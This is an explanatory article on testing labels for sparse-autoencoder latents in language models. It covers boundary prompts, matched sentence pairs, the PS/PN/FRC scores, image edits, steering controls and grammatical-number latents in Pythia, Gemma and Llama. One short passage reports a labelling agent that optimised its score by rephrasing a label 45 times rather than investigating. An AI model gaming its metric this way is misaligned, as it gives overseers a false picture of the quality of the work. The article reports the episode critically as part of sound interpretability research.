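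The trained model labeled one latent in Llama 3.1 8B as film titles that include the word "Hates". A text with three such titles produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. This supports the label, but it doesn't show that the latent activates only on film titles. A sentence like "My brother hates Mondays", which uses the word outside a film title, would test that.

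The negative examples in *SAEExplainer*'s automatic tests wouldn't have caught the mistake either, because the instructions specify sentences "completely unrelated" to the label. A more demanding test used three human judges. For each of 50 latents, they read a label and two similar passages, and had to pick the one that activated the latent. They averaged 43.67 correct with *SAEExplainer*'s labels and 31 with Neuronpedia's standard ones, where guessing would give 25. *SAEExplainer*'s labels are thus much better at ruling out similar text. But the activating passages all activated the latent strongly, so a label could do well without covering weaker activations.

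### Inputs just outside the label

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, measured how often latents fire outside their labels. Their labelling system, DAFI, uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, to write prompts that fit a label and related prompts that fall just outside it. Coverage is the share of fitting prompts that activate the latent, and boundary rejection is the share of outside prompts that do not activate it. Low coverage suggests that the label is too broad, and low boundary rejection suggests that it is too narrow.

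The comparison covered 100 latents from Gemma-2-2B:

| Labels | Coverage | Boundary rejection |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE, after testing | 84.6% | 72.8% |
| DAFI, first attempt | 83.8% | 80.4% |
| DAFI, after revision | 91.6% | 91.2% |

More than a quarter of the prompts just outside SAGE's labels still activated the latent. DAFI's first attempts are a fairer comparison than its final labels, because DAFI revises each label for up to ten rounds to raise these scores and then keeps the best version. Before any feedback from tests, DAFI's labels had about the same coverage as SAGE's and higher boundary rejection. However, DAFI asks for explicit exclusions from the start, which probably makes it easier to write prompts clearly outside the label.

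DAFI's questionable remedy for low boundary rejection is to add exclusions to the label and write harder boundary prompts. This helps if the label was vague and the prompts accidentally fitted it. But if the latent responds to more than the label describes, the label needs to be broader, and adding exclusions makes the label worse.

A label can score 100% on both coverage and boundary rejection and still be too narrow. Neuronpedia had 45 examples for latent 1830 at layer 18, and most featured the English word "the". Liu and colleagues ran all 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary through the model one at a time. Twenty-two activated the latent, and none appeared in the 45 examples. They included "InThe" (40.25), "inthe" (29.00) and the Italian words "Nei" (21.75) and "Nella" (17.75), which also mean "in the". One of DAFI's candidate labels, Italian words such as "nel" and "nella",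 then scored 100% on both measures. Yet "InThe" isn't Italian, and it activated the latent more than twice as strongly as "Nella". The boundary prompts can't have included anything like "InThe", or the label would have scored lower on boundary rejection.

The scan succeeded because it didn't depend on anyone guessing what the latent might respond to, but it leaves out context. Latent 3450, at the same layer, didn't activate on any token alone, but it activated on 39 tokens when they followed "Despite", including "soundness" and "flawless". The scan could find those words only after DAFI chose "Despite" as the context.

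### Other ways to find surprises

In July 2024 EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for labelling latents, discussed a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" is too broad for this latent, while "stop after don't" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't". The group warned that random counterexamples are a weak check on whether a label is too broad, especially for very specific latents. It also found that language models weren't good at writing text that almost contains a concept, which casts some doubt on near misses written by a model.

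Ma and colleagues avoid that difficulty by searching a corpus for near misses, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the latent off. For the Qwen latent, this search might well have returned "won't" and shown that Neuronpedia's label was too broad. It would not have shown that a label was too narrow, because it keeps only sentences that leave the latent off. To find that, a tester would also need to keep the similar sentences that activate the latent and check whether the label fits them.

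A tester who considers several rival labels has a reason to try inputs that a single label wouldn't suggest. An input that fits one label often doesn't fit another, which is how "won't" came to test "can't". As *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* points out, people can solve Wason's problem without trying to disprove their own rule. Someone considering both "even numbers that go up in twos" and "numbers that go up in equal steps" might propose 1, 5, 9 in the hope of a yes, which would rule out the first.

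Rival explanations must make different predictions for some input, and someone has to test that input. Han and colleagues found little benefit from just adding candidate labels. Predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five initial labels, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with fifteen, and the extra labels were often redundant. SAGE can also accept two rival explanations, such as "apologies" and "the word *sorry*", after separate positive tests and report them as two meanings of one latent.

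Another precaution is to have somebody who hasn't seen the label write the inputs. This person could change one thing in each of the top examples, and might replace "can't" with "cannot" without knowing that the change mattered. The experts who edited test questions for Gardner and colleagues ignored model outputs for a similar reason. The drawback is that many blind edits will test something nobody disputes.

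Besides choosing the threshold in advance, testers should record whether they expect each input to turn the latent on and how many inputs they will try. In SAGE, GPT-5 judges whether an activation is strong, partial or contradictory after seeing it. A tester who keeps going until a label passes will eventually accept some bad labels by luck. If testers can't fix the number of tests in advance, they can use statistical tests like those in Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, which allow them to stop at any point without raising the rate of false positives. Khera uses these to test whether a latent is causally necessary, but the problem of when to stop is the same for labels.

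Good tests achieve little if the final score doesn't reflect their results. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne built a labelling agent that could write matched pairs, inputs that should leave the latent off, and inputs intended to show that its own label was wrong. They scored the finished labels partly by asking a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to predict from each label which passages activated the latent. The agent came to favour whatever raised the score. In one run it rephrased a label 45 times, trying to gain 2%, without investigating further.

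Parkhamchuk and Payne also had experts label 27 latents by hand, using their own test prompts and steering. The experts' labels averaged 58% on the prediction task, compared with 85% for automatic labels written from activating examples. The experts' labels may have scored lower because the scoring model handled longer and more qualified descriptions poorly. One expert found that a latent responded to "so far", "thus far" and "to date", and the expert's label scored 59%. The automatic label, "The phrase 'so far'", left out two of the three triggers but scored 97.5%.

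## Scoring latents on matched sentence pairs

Han and colleagues started with a latent and looked for its label, whereas Jing and colleagues start with a linguistic phenomenon, such as the passive voice, and look for latents that respond to it. They collect 50 sentences that contain the phenomenon and 50 edited versions that don't, then search an SAE for latents that distinguish the two. Their method, LinguaLens, covers 99 phenomena in English and 46 in Chinese, drawn from morphology (how words are built), syntax (sentence structure), semantics (meaning) and pragmatics (how people use language in context, for instance to be polite). The researchers ran the resulting 7,250 pairs through Llama-3.1-8B, with a separate SAE for each of its 32 layers.

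### Rules for editing a sentence

In LinguaLens, the rule of changing the smallest possible unit often conflicts with the rule of keeping the meaning, which requires both versions to be true in the same circumstances. Replacing "is eaten" with "eats" is a small edit, but it turns "The fish is eaten by Ann" into "The fish eats by Ann", which makes the fish the eater. Keeping the meaning requires "Ann eats the fish", which is two words shorter because it loses "is" and "by", reverses the order of the nouns and shifts the emphasis to Ann. A latent that turns off after this edit might be responding to any of those changes.

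A few more sentences would separate the passive from some of its rivals:

| Further input | "Passive voice" predicts | Rival | Rival predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fish is swimming by Ann | off | "sentences with *is* and *by*" | on |
| The fish, Ann eats | off | "sentences that open with the thing acted on" | on |
| Ann saw fish eaten by gulls | on | "sentences with *is* and *by*" | off |

For some phenomena, such as the past tense and negative prefixes, no edit can preserve the meaning. Changing "unhappy" to "happy", for example, reverses the meaning of most sentences. Other edits break the grammar, such as changing "I like these books" to "I like these book". A latent that responds to agreement between words could distinguish these two versions without responding to plurals.

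An earlier version of the paper covered only 18 phenomena but gave most sentences two counterparts. For "The roof of the house was damaged in the storm", one counterpart drops only "of". The other is "She is afraid of spiders", a cue-only input that keeps "of" but doesn't use it for possession. Almost every other word changes, so the match is loose, but it would still expose a latent that responds to the word "of" rather than to possession. The larger dataset has only one counterpart per sentence.

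The earlier version also gives activations for a latent labelled "simile". Its activation at "like" was 3.288 on "Her eyes sparkled like stars in the night sky", but 0.557, or 17% as much, on "He looks like his father", where "like" describes a literal resemblance. This is good evidence against the label "the word *like*". A pair that deleted "like stars" could not have provided it, because the deletion removes the word and the simile together.

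### From pairs to scores

The simplest score is the mean difference in activation. For latent k and N pairs, it is

Dₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ [aₖ(sᵢ⁺) − aₖ(sᵢ⁻)]

Here sᵢ⁺ is the sentence with the phenomenon, sᵢ⁻ is its edited counterpart and aₖ is the latent's activation. Rises and falls in activation cancel out in this formula, whereas Melo and colleagues discarded the direction of each change when they compared buggy and repaired functions.

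A large mean difference can still come from a few pairs with very high activations, so Jing and colleagues also count how often the latent switches. Suppose that 50 pairs give these invented results:

| With the phenomenon | After the edit | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | 36 |
| off | off | 9 |
| on | on | 4 |
| off | on | 1 |

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the phenomenon turns the latent on, given that the latent is off without it. The latent is off in 45 of the edited sentences, and it is on in the original for 36 of those pairs, so PS = 36/45 = 0.80. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that removing the phenomenon turns the latent off, given that the latent is on with it. The latent is on in 40 of the original sentences, and it is off in the edited version for 36 of those pairs, so PN = 36/40 = 0.90.

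The researchers combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either score is low. They call it feature representation confidence (FRC):

FRC = 2 × PS × PN / (PS + PN) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.90 / 1.70 ≈ 0.85

A low PS means the latent often fails to activate when the phenomenon is present, and a low PN means it often still activates when the phenomenon is absent.

Neither score uses the last row of the table, which counts reversed pairs, where the latent is on only *without* the phenomenon. A latent could be on only with the phenomenon in 20 pairs, only without it in 26, off in both versions in 2 and on in both in 2. Its PS and PN would both be 20/22, so its FRC would be 0.91. That is higher than the FRC of the latent in the table, even though this latent is on more often without the phenomenon than with it. The formulas in the earlier version of the paper subtract reversed pairs, so they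 would give the latent in the table a PS of 35/45 and a PN of 35/40, and this one negative scores. LinguaLens has other steps that might remove this latent, including a filter on the size of the mean difference, but a tester who uses FRC should also report the reversed pairs.

### A threshold of zero

These counts depend on the threshold for calling a latent "on". The paper counts a latent as on when its activation is at least its median over the full corpus. That works for a quantity that is usually positive, but SAE latents are usually off. If a latent's median is zero, it counts as on in every sentence, including those where its activation is zero.

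For example, the latent in the table has a positive activation in 45 of the 100 sentences, so its median activation is zero and the written rule counts it as on in all 100. PN falls from 0.90 to zero because the latent never switches off, and PS becomes 0/0 because it is not off in any edited sentence. Almost every latent would have this problem over a broader corpus. The published scores are well above zero, so the researchers probably calculated them differently, perhaps by requiring an activation strictly above the median.

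For PN, the earlier version ignored activations below one-fifth of the maximum, which is a more sensible rule for a sparse latent. It would discard the 0.557 on "He looks like his father" if the maximum is at least the 3.288 on the simile. But the rule could still keep an activation that the paper describes as weak. A latent for intransitive verbs (verbs without an object) had an activation of 0.362 on "drove" in "She drove the car to the supermarket", which is 26% of its 1.368 on "traveled" in a matching sentence. The rule would discard the 0.362 only if the latent's maximum were above 1.81.

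Counting sentences has one practical advantage over adding up activations, because it can rank the relevant latent higher. When the researchers ranked latents by total activation on sentences containing similes, their simile latent came 1,135th. It came 29th when they ranked latents by the share of sentences in which each was active, and 13th after they removed 42 latents that were active on nearly all kinds of text.

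### Scores for 145 phenomena

Jing and colleagues report these averages for the latents they selected:

| Area | English PS | English PN | English FRC | Chinese PS | Chinese PN | Chinese FRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Syntax | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Semantics | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Pragmatics | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

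PN is higher than PS in every row, in both languages, so the selected latents are better at turning off when the phenomenon disappears than at turning on whenever it is present. That could happen if a textbook linguistic phenomenon covers more than any one latent responds to. For example, a latent might respond to only some negative prefixes, so the textbook name would be too broad a label for it.

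The gap between 0.82 and 0.86 for syntax doesn't mean that the model represents Chinese syntax more clearly. The two lists contain different phenomena. Chinese morphology includes the repetition of word parts and a plural suffix for people, while the English list has many kinds of prefix. (Whether one latent responds to the same content in both languages is a question for translation tests.)

### Choosing and scoring latents on the same pairs

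LinguaLens's scores are probably too high, because it uses the same 50 pairs to choose the latents and to score them. For each phenomenon, it keeps the latents whose mean differences are in the top quarter by absolute value, ranks them by FRC, and uses GPT-4o to check whether the activations of the top ten fit the phenomenon. If more than three pass, the reported average includes only the three with the highest FRC.

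The search covers so many latents that some will do well on 50 pairs by luck. THU-KEG's *OpenSAE-LLaMA-3.1-Layer_13*, which holds the SAE for one layer, consists mainly of two files of about 4.3 gigabytes each. At four bytes per weight, that is enough for about 262,000 latents.

Suppose 1,000 latents have a true PS of 0.60 for some phenomenon, and each is off on 45 of the edited sentences. Each has about a 0.4% chance of turning on in at least 36 of those 45 pairs, which would give it a measured PS of 0.80 or more. Three or four of the 1,000 would probably reach that score by chance. If no latent were truly better, they would rank highest with a published PS of 0.80 or more, but they would average 0.60 on new pairs. GPT-4o's check can reject a latent whose activations look unrelated to the phenomenon, but it can't correct a score inflated by chance.

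The remedy is to choose latents on some pairs and score them on others. Splitting the 50 pairs in half would remove this source of luck, though each half would give only a rough estimate. The scoring pairs should also differ in style from those used to choose the latents. For the earlier dataset, the researchers wrote 5–10 examples of each kind by hand, had an OpenAI model generate most of the rest, and reviewed them all. If the generated examples often followed certain sentence patterns, both halves would contain those patterns, and a latent that responds to one of them could pass again on the held-out half.

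### Editing one attribute of an image

A study of image models separates matching latents to attributes from testing the matches. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, trained SAEs on CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn an image into a list of numbers. They first used photographs that people had annotated with attributes, such as "striped breast", to find up to three latents that together matched each attribute. They then tested the matches on pairs of images in which the image generator Flux2 had changed one attribute of a bird or removed one kind of object. The edits start from photographs in the same collections, so the images aren't entirely new, but the test measures how the latents change after an edit, which the matching step never used.

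Their measure keeps the direction of the change. For the latents matched to one attribute, the signed response to an edit is

δ = (1 if any of them is on after the edit, otherwise 0) − (1 if any of them was on before, otherwise 0)

The result is +1 if the group turns on, −1 if it turns off and 0 if it stays the same. If an edit changes a bird's breast from solid to spotted, the "spotted" latents should give +1 and the "solid" latents −1. The final score is the average response for added attributes minus the average for removed ones, so a perfect score is 2 for birds and 1 for object removals, which add nothing. Reversed pairs lower a latent's score under this measure. In the invented sentence data, the average response to removing the phenomenon would be (1 − 36)/50 = −0.70.

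The final collections contain 2,933 pairs of bird images, covering 43 attributes, and 2,534 pairs with an object removed. On both, untrained SAEs and random activations scored nearly zero. The quality of the initial matches was a less reliable measure, because it improved steadily even in untrained SAEs as the number of latents rose from 128 to 4,096, which gave more chances of a lucky match. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the untrained result when they compare matches across SAEs of different sizes. LinguaLens searches about 64 times as many latents per layer as the largest of these SAEs, so an untrained SAE would be a useful comparison there too.

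After that correction, a better match still didn't guarantee a better response to edits. In TopK SAEs trained on CLIP's representations of birds, matches kept improving as the number of latents grew to 2,048, while the edit score peaked early and then fell sharply. One latent that matched "sports ball" suggests how this can happen. The four images that activated it most strongly all showed tennis, but one had no visible ball. Removing the ball and leaving the court would test whether the latent responds to the ball or to tennis.

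Klotz and colleagues also checked attributes that the edit was supposed to leave unchanged. The latents matched to those attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for objects. The researchers call this low, but one in five matters if a tester wants to use a single pair as evidence.

Some of that change may come from faulty edits. An automatic classifier approved 2,504 of the object removals, but human reviewers then rejected 903 of them, mostly because part of the object remained. In a blind check of bird images that the classifier had approved, reviewers rejected 10.7%. Sentences are easier to inspect than images, but a language model that edits thousands of them can also fail to remove all of a phenomenon.

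### Weak effects on the output

Jing and colleagues also tested whether their latents affect what Llama writes. They set a latent to 10 to strengthen a phenomenon or to 0 to weaken it, and GPT-4o compared the output with the unmodified model's. As controls, they did the same with random latents from the same layer. The table gives the percentage of outputs in which GPT-4o saw the intended change:

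| Latent's label | Set to 10 | Random latents set to 10 | Set to 0 | Random latents set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12 | 4 | 48 | 44 |
| Linking verb | 52 | 24 | 48 | 40 |
| Causality | 32 | 20 | 40 | 36 |
| Simile | 72 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| Politeness | 60 | 32 | 44 | 20 |

The random controls are essential here. Setting the simile latent to 10 counted as a success 72% of the time, but the rate for random latents was 52%. With 50 outputs per condition, differences of up to about 20 percentage points can arise by chance when the rates are near 50%. Only the politeness latent clearly passes in both directions. When set to zero, the other four latents did at most 8 points better than random ones, and the simile latent did slightly worse.

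The researchers nevertheless conclude that all their latents have clear causal effects. Their combined score doesn't support that, because it counts half the size of an effect in the wrong direction as positive. A larger effect in the wrong direction would therefore raise the score.

Random latents are also a poor control in experiments that set a latent to zero. The SAE keeps only 128 latents active at each token, so a random one is almost always zero already, and setting it to zero changes nothing. Active latents unrelated to the phenomenon would be a fairer comparison.

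Setting latents to 10 has the opposite problem. The past-tense latent is in layer 8, where the English morphology latents had an average maximum of 0.35, so 10 was probably almost 30 times its normal peak. The output became incoherent, although, according to the earlier version of the paper, it contained more past-tense verbs.

Jing and colleagues suggest that the effects are weak because several latents control each phenomenon, so the others compensate when one is missing. Their follow-up gives this little support. In layer 26, they changed up to four latents for simile or for politeness at once, and the effect barely grew after allowing for the random controls. Latents in other layers could still be compensating.

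### Why a good score need not predict an effect

Guo and colleagues explain more generally that a score based on how activations vary across prompts doesn't determine the effect of changing a latent directly, even with unlimited prompts. Suppose two numbers inside a model are equal on every prompt, and the output depends only on the second. Across prompts, the output rises by 1 whenever the first number rises by 1, but raising the first number alone doesn't change the output. Similarly, a latent could track the passive perfectly while the model's output depended on something else that always accompanies the passive.

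To predict an intervention, Guo and colleagues use the model's gradient, which gives the rate at which the output would change if somebody nudged each internal number. They multiply the planned edit by the gradient and average over prompts:

α = average of (edit × gradient)

For the latents examined, this predicted effect was typically only 2.8–4.6% as large as the slope from comparing activations and outputs across prompts. When zeroing a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of that effect in 91–97% of cases, far more often than the slope did.

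They also chose latents on one set of prompts and tested them on another. For every combination of model and task, zeroing sets of up to ten latents chosen by gradient had larger average effects than zeroing sets chosen by correlation or slope. The gradient is therefore the better way to choose latents for changing a model's output, but it doesn't replace sentence pairs for finding out what a latent detects.

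The gradient is also reliable only for modest edits. It usually still predicted the effect well when Guo and colleagues steered a latent by an amount scaled to its highest observed activation. At five times that amount, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half in most cases. LinguaLens used a much larger setting than this for the past tense.

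## Singular and plural in Pythia-70M: why one pair is not enough

In English, a present-tense verb agrees with its subject in number. "The man that the dog bites" should continue with a singular verb like "is", and "The men that the dog bites" with a plural one like "are". The nearest noun is "dog" both times, so a model can't get both right by matching the verb to the last noun. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used pairs like this to find the latents that carry number in Pythia-70M, a small open model with six layers. Several latents looked like simple "plural" latents until the researchers tried other nouns and sentence structures, or checked what the latents did without steering.

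### The sentences

They used four sets of sentence pairs, each with its own structure, or frame:

| Frame | Singular prompt | Plural prompt | The next verb agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The man in the park | The men in the park | the main subject |
| Relative clause | The man that the dog bites | The men that the dog bites | the main subject |
| Embedded subject | The man that the dog | The man that the dogs | the noun inside the clause |
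| Long relative clause | The bird that he's out in the woods looking for | The birds that he's out in the woods looking for | the main subject |

The first three sets come from *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which adapted them from *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021). Finlayson and colleagues built their sentences from templates because, in natural text, a model might pick the right verb just because it often appeared with that noun in the training data. Solinsky and Pakhomov added 200 long pairs, which they wrote with ChatGPT and edited by hand.

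Every prompt in a set has the same number of tokens. The researchers did this mainly to process many prompts at once, but it also means that length can't explain why a latent responds differently to singular and plural prompts. They acknowledge that this prevents them from looking for mechanisms that work across different lengths.

### Scoring 367 verbs

Solinsky and Pakhomov scored 367 verbs rather than just comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are", which would be simplest. They warn against relying on one verb, because "is" and "are" also form the present progressive ("is eating"), and a latent might affect that instead of number. They required both forms of each verb to be single tokens, which excluded "uphold" because Pythia splits "upholds" in two. They also left out words that are often nouns, such as "houses".

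For each verb, the score starts from

ln(P(singular form) / P(plural form))

which is positive when the singular form is more likely. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia gave "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and "shoot" 0.00005. The result is ln(7/5) ≈ 0.34, which favours the wrong form. Pythia often makes this mistake with very unlikely verbs, so the researchers give them less weight. The weight is −1/ln(p), where p is the combined probability of the two forms. For "shoots" and "shoot" it is 0.11, while a verb with a combined probability of 0.1 gets 0.43. The second verb is more than 800 times as likely but counts only four times as much, so common verbs like "is" can't drown out the rest. The score also penalises edits that make a verb more or less likely in both forms, because number should affect only which form the model picks.

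Scoring the two sentences of a pair together also avoids giving a model credit for always preferring the same verb form. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested larger Pythia models at different stages of training. Early on, the models gave the singular verb a higher probability whether the subject was singular or plural, so they would have scored about 50% if each sentence had counted separately. But the study counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right, and none of the early models reached 2% on that measure.

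### Cliff's delta

An SAE has too many latents for a researcher to edit each one and recalculate the verb score. Solinsky and Pakhomov first looked for latents with clearly different activations on singular and plural prompts, using a statistic called Cliff's delta. It compares every plural prompt with every singular prompt:

δ = (comparisons where the plural is higher − comparisons where the singular is higher) / all comparisons

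Suppose a latent's activations are 0, 0 and 1 on three singular prompts, and 0.5, 2 and 3 on three plural ones. Comparing each plural activation with each singular one gives nine comparisons. The 2 and the 3 are higher than all three singular values, and the 0.5 is higher than the two zeros but lower than the 1. The plural is therefore higher in eight comparisons and the singular in one, so δ = (8 − 1)/9 ≈ 0.78. A δ of 1 means every plural activation is higher than every singular one, −1 means the reverse, and values near 0 mean the two groups overlap heavily. The researchers kept latents with δ above 0.7 or below −0.7.

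(The paper describes the sign in both directions. One passage also says that latents below 0.7 were dropped, which would remove all the latents on one side, but the results include both kinds.)

Unlike PS, PN and FRC, Cliff's delta doesn't need a threshold for when a latent counts as on. It also isn't distorted by one huge activation, since changing the 3 in the example to 300 would leave delta at 0.78. But it ignores the size of a difference, so a latent at 0 on every singular prompt and 0.01 on every plural one gets a perfect score. And it ignores which sentences belong together as pairs, so it can't show that a latent changed when only the subject did.

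The choice of nouns can decide whether a latent passes. A latent that is on for 60% of the plural prompts and off for all other prompts has a delta of 0.60 and fails. A latent that responds only to plural nouns for people would therefore pass if most subjects were people, and would look like a latent for plurals in general. Marks and colleagues illustrate all four of their frames with people as subjects, such as "parents", "athlete" and "secretaries".

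### What one pair hides

Testing only one pair, such as "The child plays" and "The children play", can make a latent look more general than it is. A latent that is on at "children" and off at "child" could be labelled "plural nouns", but Solinsky and Pakhomov found that one such candidate, we:108, was more specific. (The "we" means that it belongs to the SAE for Pythia's embeddings, the vectors that tokens start with before the model takes context into account.) They listed the tokens with the highest values for this latent and concluded that it mostly represents people, as in "women", "teachers" and "voters". "People and organisations" might be a better label, because the list also includes "hospitals", "universities" and "firms".

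Other plural latents covered different kinds of nouns. The strongest tokens for we:1173 were mostly objects, such as "balloons", "lamps" and "trucks", while those for we:365 related to art, learning and religion, such as "songs", "textbooks" and "churches". These lists include only the strongest tokens, so we:108 may still activate weakly on "lamps". Measuring it on "lamp" and "lamps" would show whether it does.

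The sentence frame can mislead a tester in the same way. Latent 4:attn:429 promotes plural verbs, but Pythia uses it for agreement only when other words come between the subject and its verb. Its name means latent 429 in the SAE for the attention output of layer 4, counting from zero. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information from one token to another, so it makes sense that a latent there would matter when the subject is some distance away. (The paper once calls this latent 4:mlp:429, which would belong to a different SAE, but the plots and the main results all use 4:attn:429.)

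Varying both the noun and the frame separates the possible labels. The table shows whether a latent with each label should switch on at the last word when the noun changes from singular to plural:

| Pair | "Plural subject" | "Plural people" | "Plural subject at a distance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The child / The children | yes | yes | no |
| The child in the park / The children in the park | yes | yes | yes |
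| The lamp / The lamps | yes | no | no |
| The lamp in the park / The lamps in the park | yes | no | yes |

The second pair does not distinguish between any of these labels, and adding more pairs about people in parks would not help. The last two pairs are enough to distinguish all three.

A tester who already has prompts like "The man in the park" will probably learn more by adding "The man" than by adding "The man that the dog bites". Marks and colleagues traced the latents that Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B use for agreement, and found that more than 85% were the same for prepositional phrases and relative clauses. There was less overlap with frames in which the verb directly follows its subject. Finlayson and colleagues had already found that GPT-2 uses a separate mechanism in that case.

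Testing with new words matters most for latents in the early layers, because early parts of a model tend to process specific tokens. For this reason, Marks and colleagues left out the first third of each set of latents and connections when they tested their results on new sentences, which contained different tokens.

### The latent that passed only when forced

Latent 4:mlp:961 passed the tests that had exposed problems with other latents. When the researchers set it to a high value at the last token of every relative-clause prompt, it strongly and consistently promoted plural verbs. Because they used the whole set of prompts and their full verb score, the result didn't depend on one sentence or on "is" and "are" alone. "The next verb should be plural" looked like a good label.

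They then stopped setting the latent and recorded its ordinary activations at the same position. They grouped the sentences by the number of both nouns, the main subject and the noun in the embedded clause. Two labels make different predictions for these groups:

| Prompt | Correct next verb | "The next verb should be plural" | "The noun in the clause is plural" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man that the dog bites | is | off | off |
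| The men that the dog bites | are | on | off |
| The man that the dogs bite | is | off | on |
| The men that the dogs bite | are | on | on |

The latent's activations matched the number of the noun in the relative clause. After "The men that the dog bites", which needs a plural verb next, the latent behaved as it would after a singular subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov concluded that Pythia doesn't use this latent for agreement across a relative clause.

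The latent may be useful one word earlier, at "dogs" in "The man that the dogs bite", where the model has to predict a verb that agrees with "dogs". The researchers found that the model uses some verb latents in the same part of layer 4 for this frame but not for the others. The latent might also respond to the verb's ending, since "bites" and "bite" change along with the noun in the table. "The man that the dogs bit" would test this, because "bit" is the same in the singular and the plural.

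Steering had tested only the latent's effect, not what activates it. The researchers therefore also required that, when the model runs normally, a latent's activations fall into one range where its label applies and a separate range where it doesn't.

Checking ordinary activations also improves the label for 4:attn:429. After a plural main subject, this latent is active on every word of a long embedded clause, even though most of those words don't come just before a verb that agrees with the subject. It is also mildly active after "The boys that the mother", where the next verb should be singular. There it wrongly pushes Pythia towards a plural verb, and removing it makes singular verbs more likely. "The main subject is plural" is therefore a better description of what activates the latent than "the next verb should be plural", although the latent's effect is to promote plural verbs.

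### Removing and adding the plural

To measure how much a latent matters, Solinsky and Pakhomov swapped its value between the two sentences of a pair. This keeps each value within a range that the latent reaches by itself, unlike the very high settings that researchers often use for steering. Copying the singular sentence's value into the plural sentence removes the plural signal carried by that latent, and the opposite swap adds it. The strength of a removal is

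(score after the swap − score of the plural sentence) / (score of the singular sentence − score of the plural sentence)

Suppose the verb score is 2 for the singular sentence and −2 for the plural one, and the swap raises the plural sentence's score to 0.24. The strength is then 2.24/4 = 0.56, so the swap covered 56% of the distance between the two scores. Adding the plural works the same way in reverse.

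The researchers trained SAEs on the embeddings of two larger models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and repeated the test. These are the results for the strongest plural latent in each model:

| Model and latent | Frame | Removing the plural | Adding the plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, we:97 | prepositional phrase | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| | relative clause | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| | embedded subject | 0.74 | 0.19 |
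| Gemma-2-2B, we:533 | prepositional phrase | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| | relative clause | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| | embedded subject | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, we:440 | prepositional phrase | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| | relative clause | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| | embedded subject | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The 1.10 means the edited plural sentence favoured singular verbs even more than the real singular sentence did. In Pythia and Gemma, removing the plural works much better than adding it, but the opposite is true for Llama's main latent.

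Latents for singular nouns were much harder to find. Across the three models and three frames, the only embedding latent with a sizeable effect that was higher for singular nouns was Llama's we:5548. It had a strength of 0.32 in both directions and appeared only in the embedded-subject frame. (Some singular latents also appeared in Pythia's long relative clauses.) Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mostly mark plural nouns and treat a noun as singular when the mark is missing, which linguists call a privative system.

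The scarcity of singular latents is the strongest evidence for that conclusion, because it doesn't seem to come from the search method. The researchers first used gradients to pick promising latents, but this missed important ones in the larger models. They then tested all 16,384 embedding latents in Gemma and all 32,768 in Llama. Gradients can therefore be a poor filter, especially in early layers, even though Guo and colleagues found that they usually predict the direction of an edit's effect.

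The difference between removing and adding is weaker evidence, at least in Pythia, where it could have another cause. If Pythia treats a noun as plural only when several plural latents are active together, removing any one of them would have a large effect and adding only one would have a small effect. Eight embedding latents passed the researchers' cut-off for relative clauses. Their removal strengths add up to 3.60 and their adding strengths to 0.79. Since 1 is the whole distance between the two sentences, the eight removals can't be separate contributions. Adding all eight latents at once would show whether adding is really weaker. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because only one latent passed for prepositional phrases in Gemma, and removing it still had almost twice the effect of adding it.

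The pattern also doesn't extend neatly from nouns to verbs. According to the paper's abstract, latents for singular verbs are less effective than those for plural verbs. But in the results, a latent at Pythia's output, wu:3016, promotes singular verbs by default, and plural nouns influence the verb mainly by suppressing this latent, which makes it one of the most important in the study.

Not all models seem to share a singular default. Finlayson and colleagues found that GPT-2 favoured the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects in every frame, and suggested that plural verbs might be its default. This may be partly because a plural form such as "like" is also the infinitive, so a model may give it a higher probability in general. Swapping latents between paired sentences largely avoids this problem, because a preference that affects both sentences equally cancels out. The larger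 models' results cover only embeddings, so they don't show whether Gemma or Llama has anything like 4:attn:429.

### Changing a word that should not matter

The first tests of latent 4:mlp:961 were misleading because they didn't vary the second noun separately. Another way to make this mistake is to always give the second noun the opposite number from the subject. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) used 1,200 prompts of this kind, such as "the key to the cabinets" and "the keys to the cabinet". They are a hard test of whether a model chooses the right verb, because the nearest noun always matches the wrong verb form. But they would be a poor test of a latent. The second noun is singular exactly when the subject is plural, so a latent that responds to a singular second noun would look just like one that responds to a plural subject.

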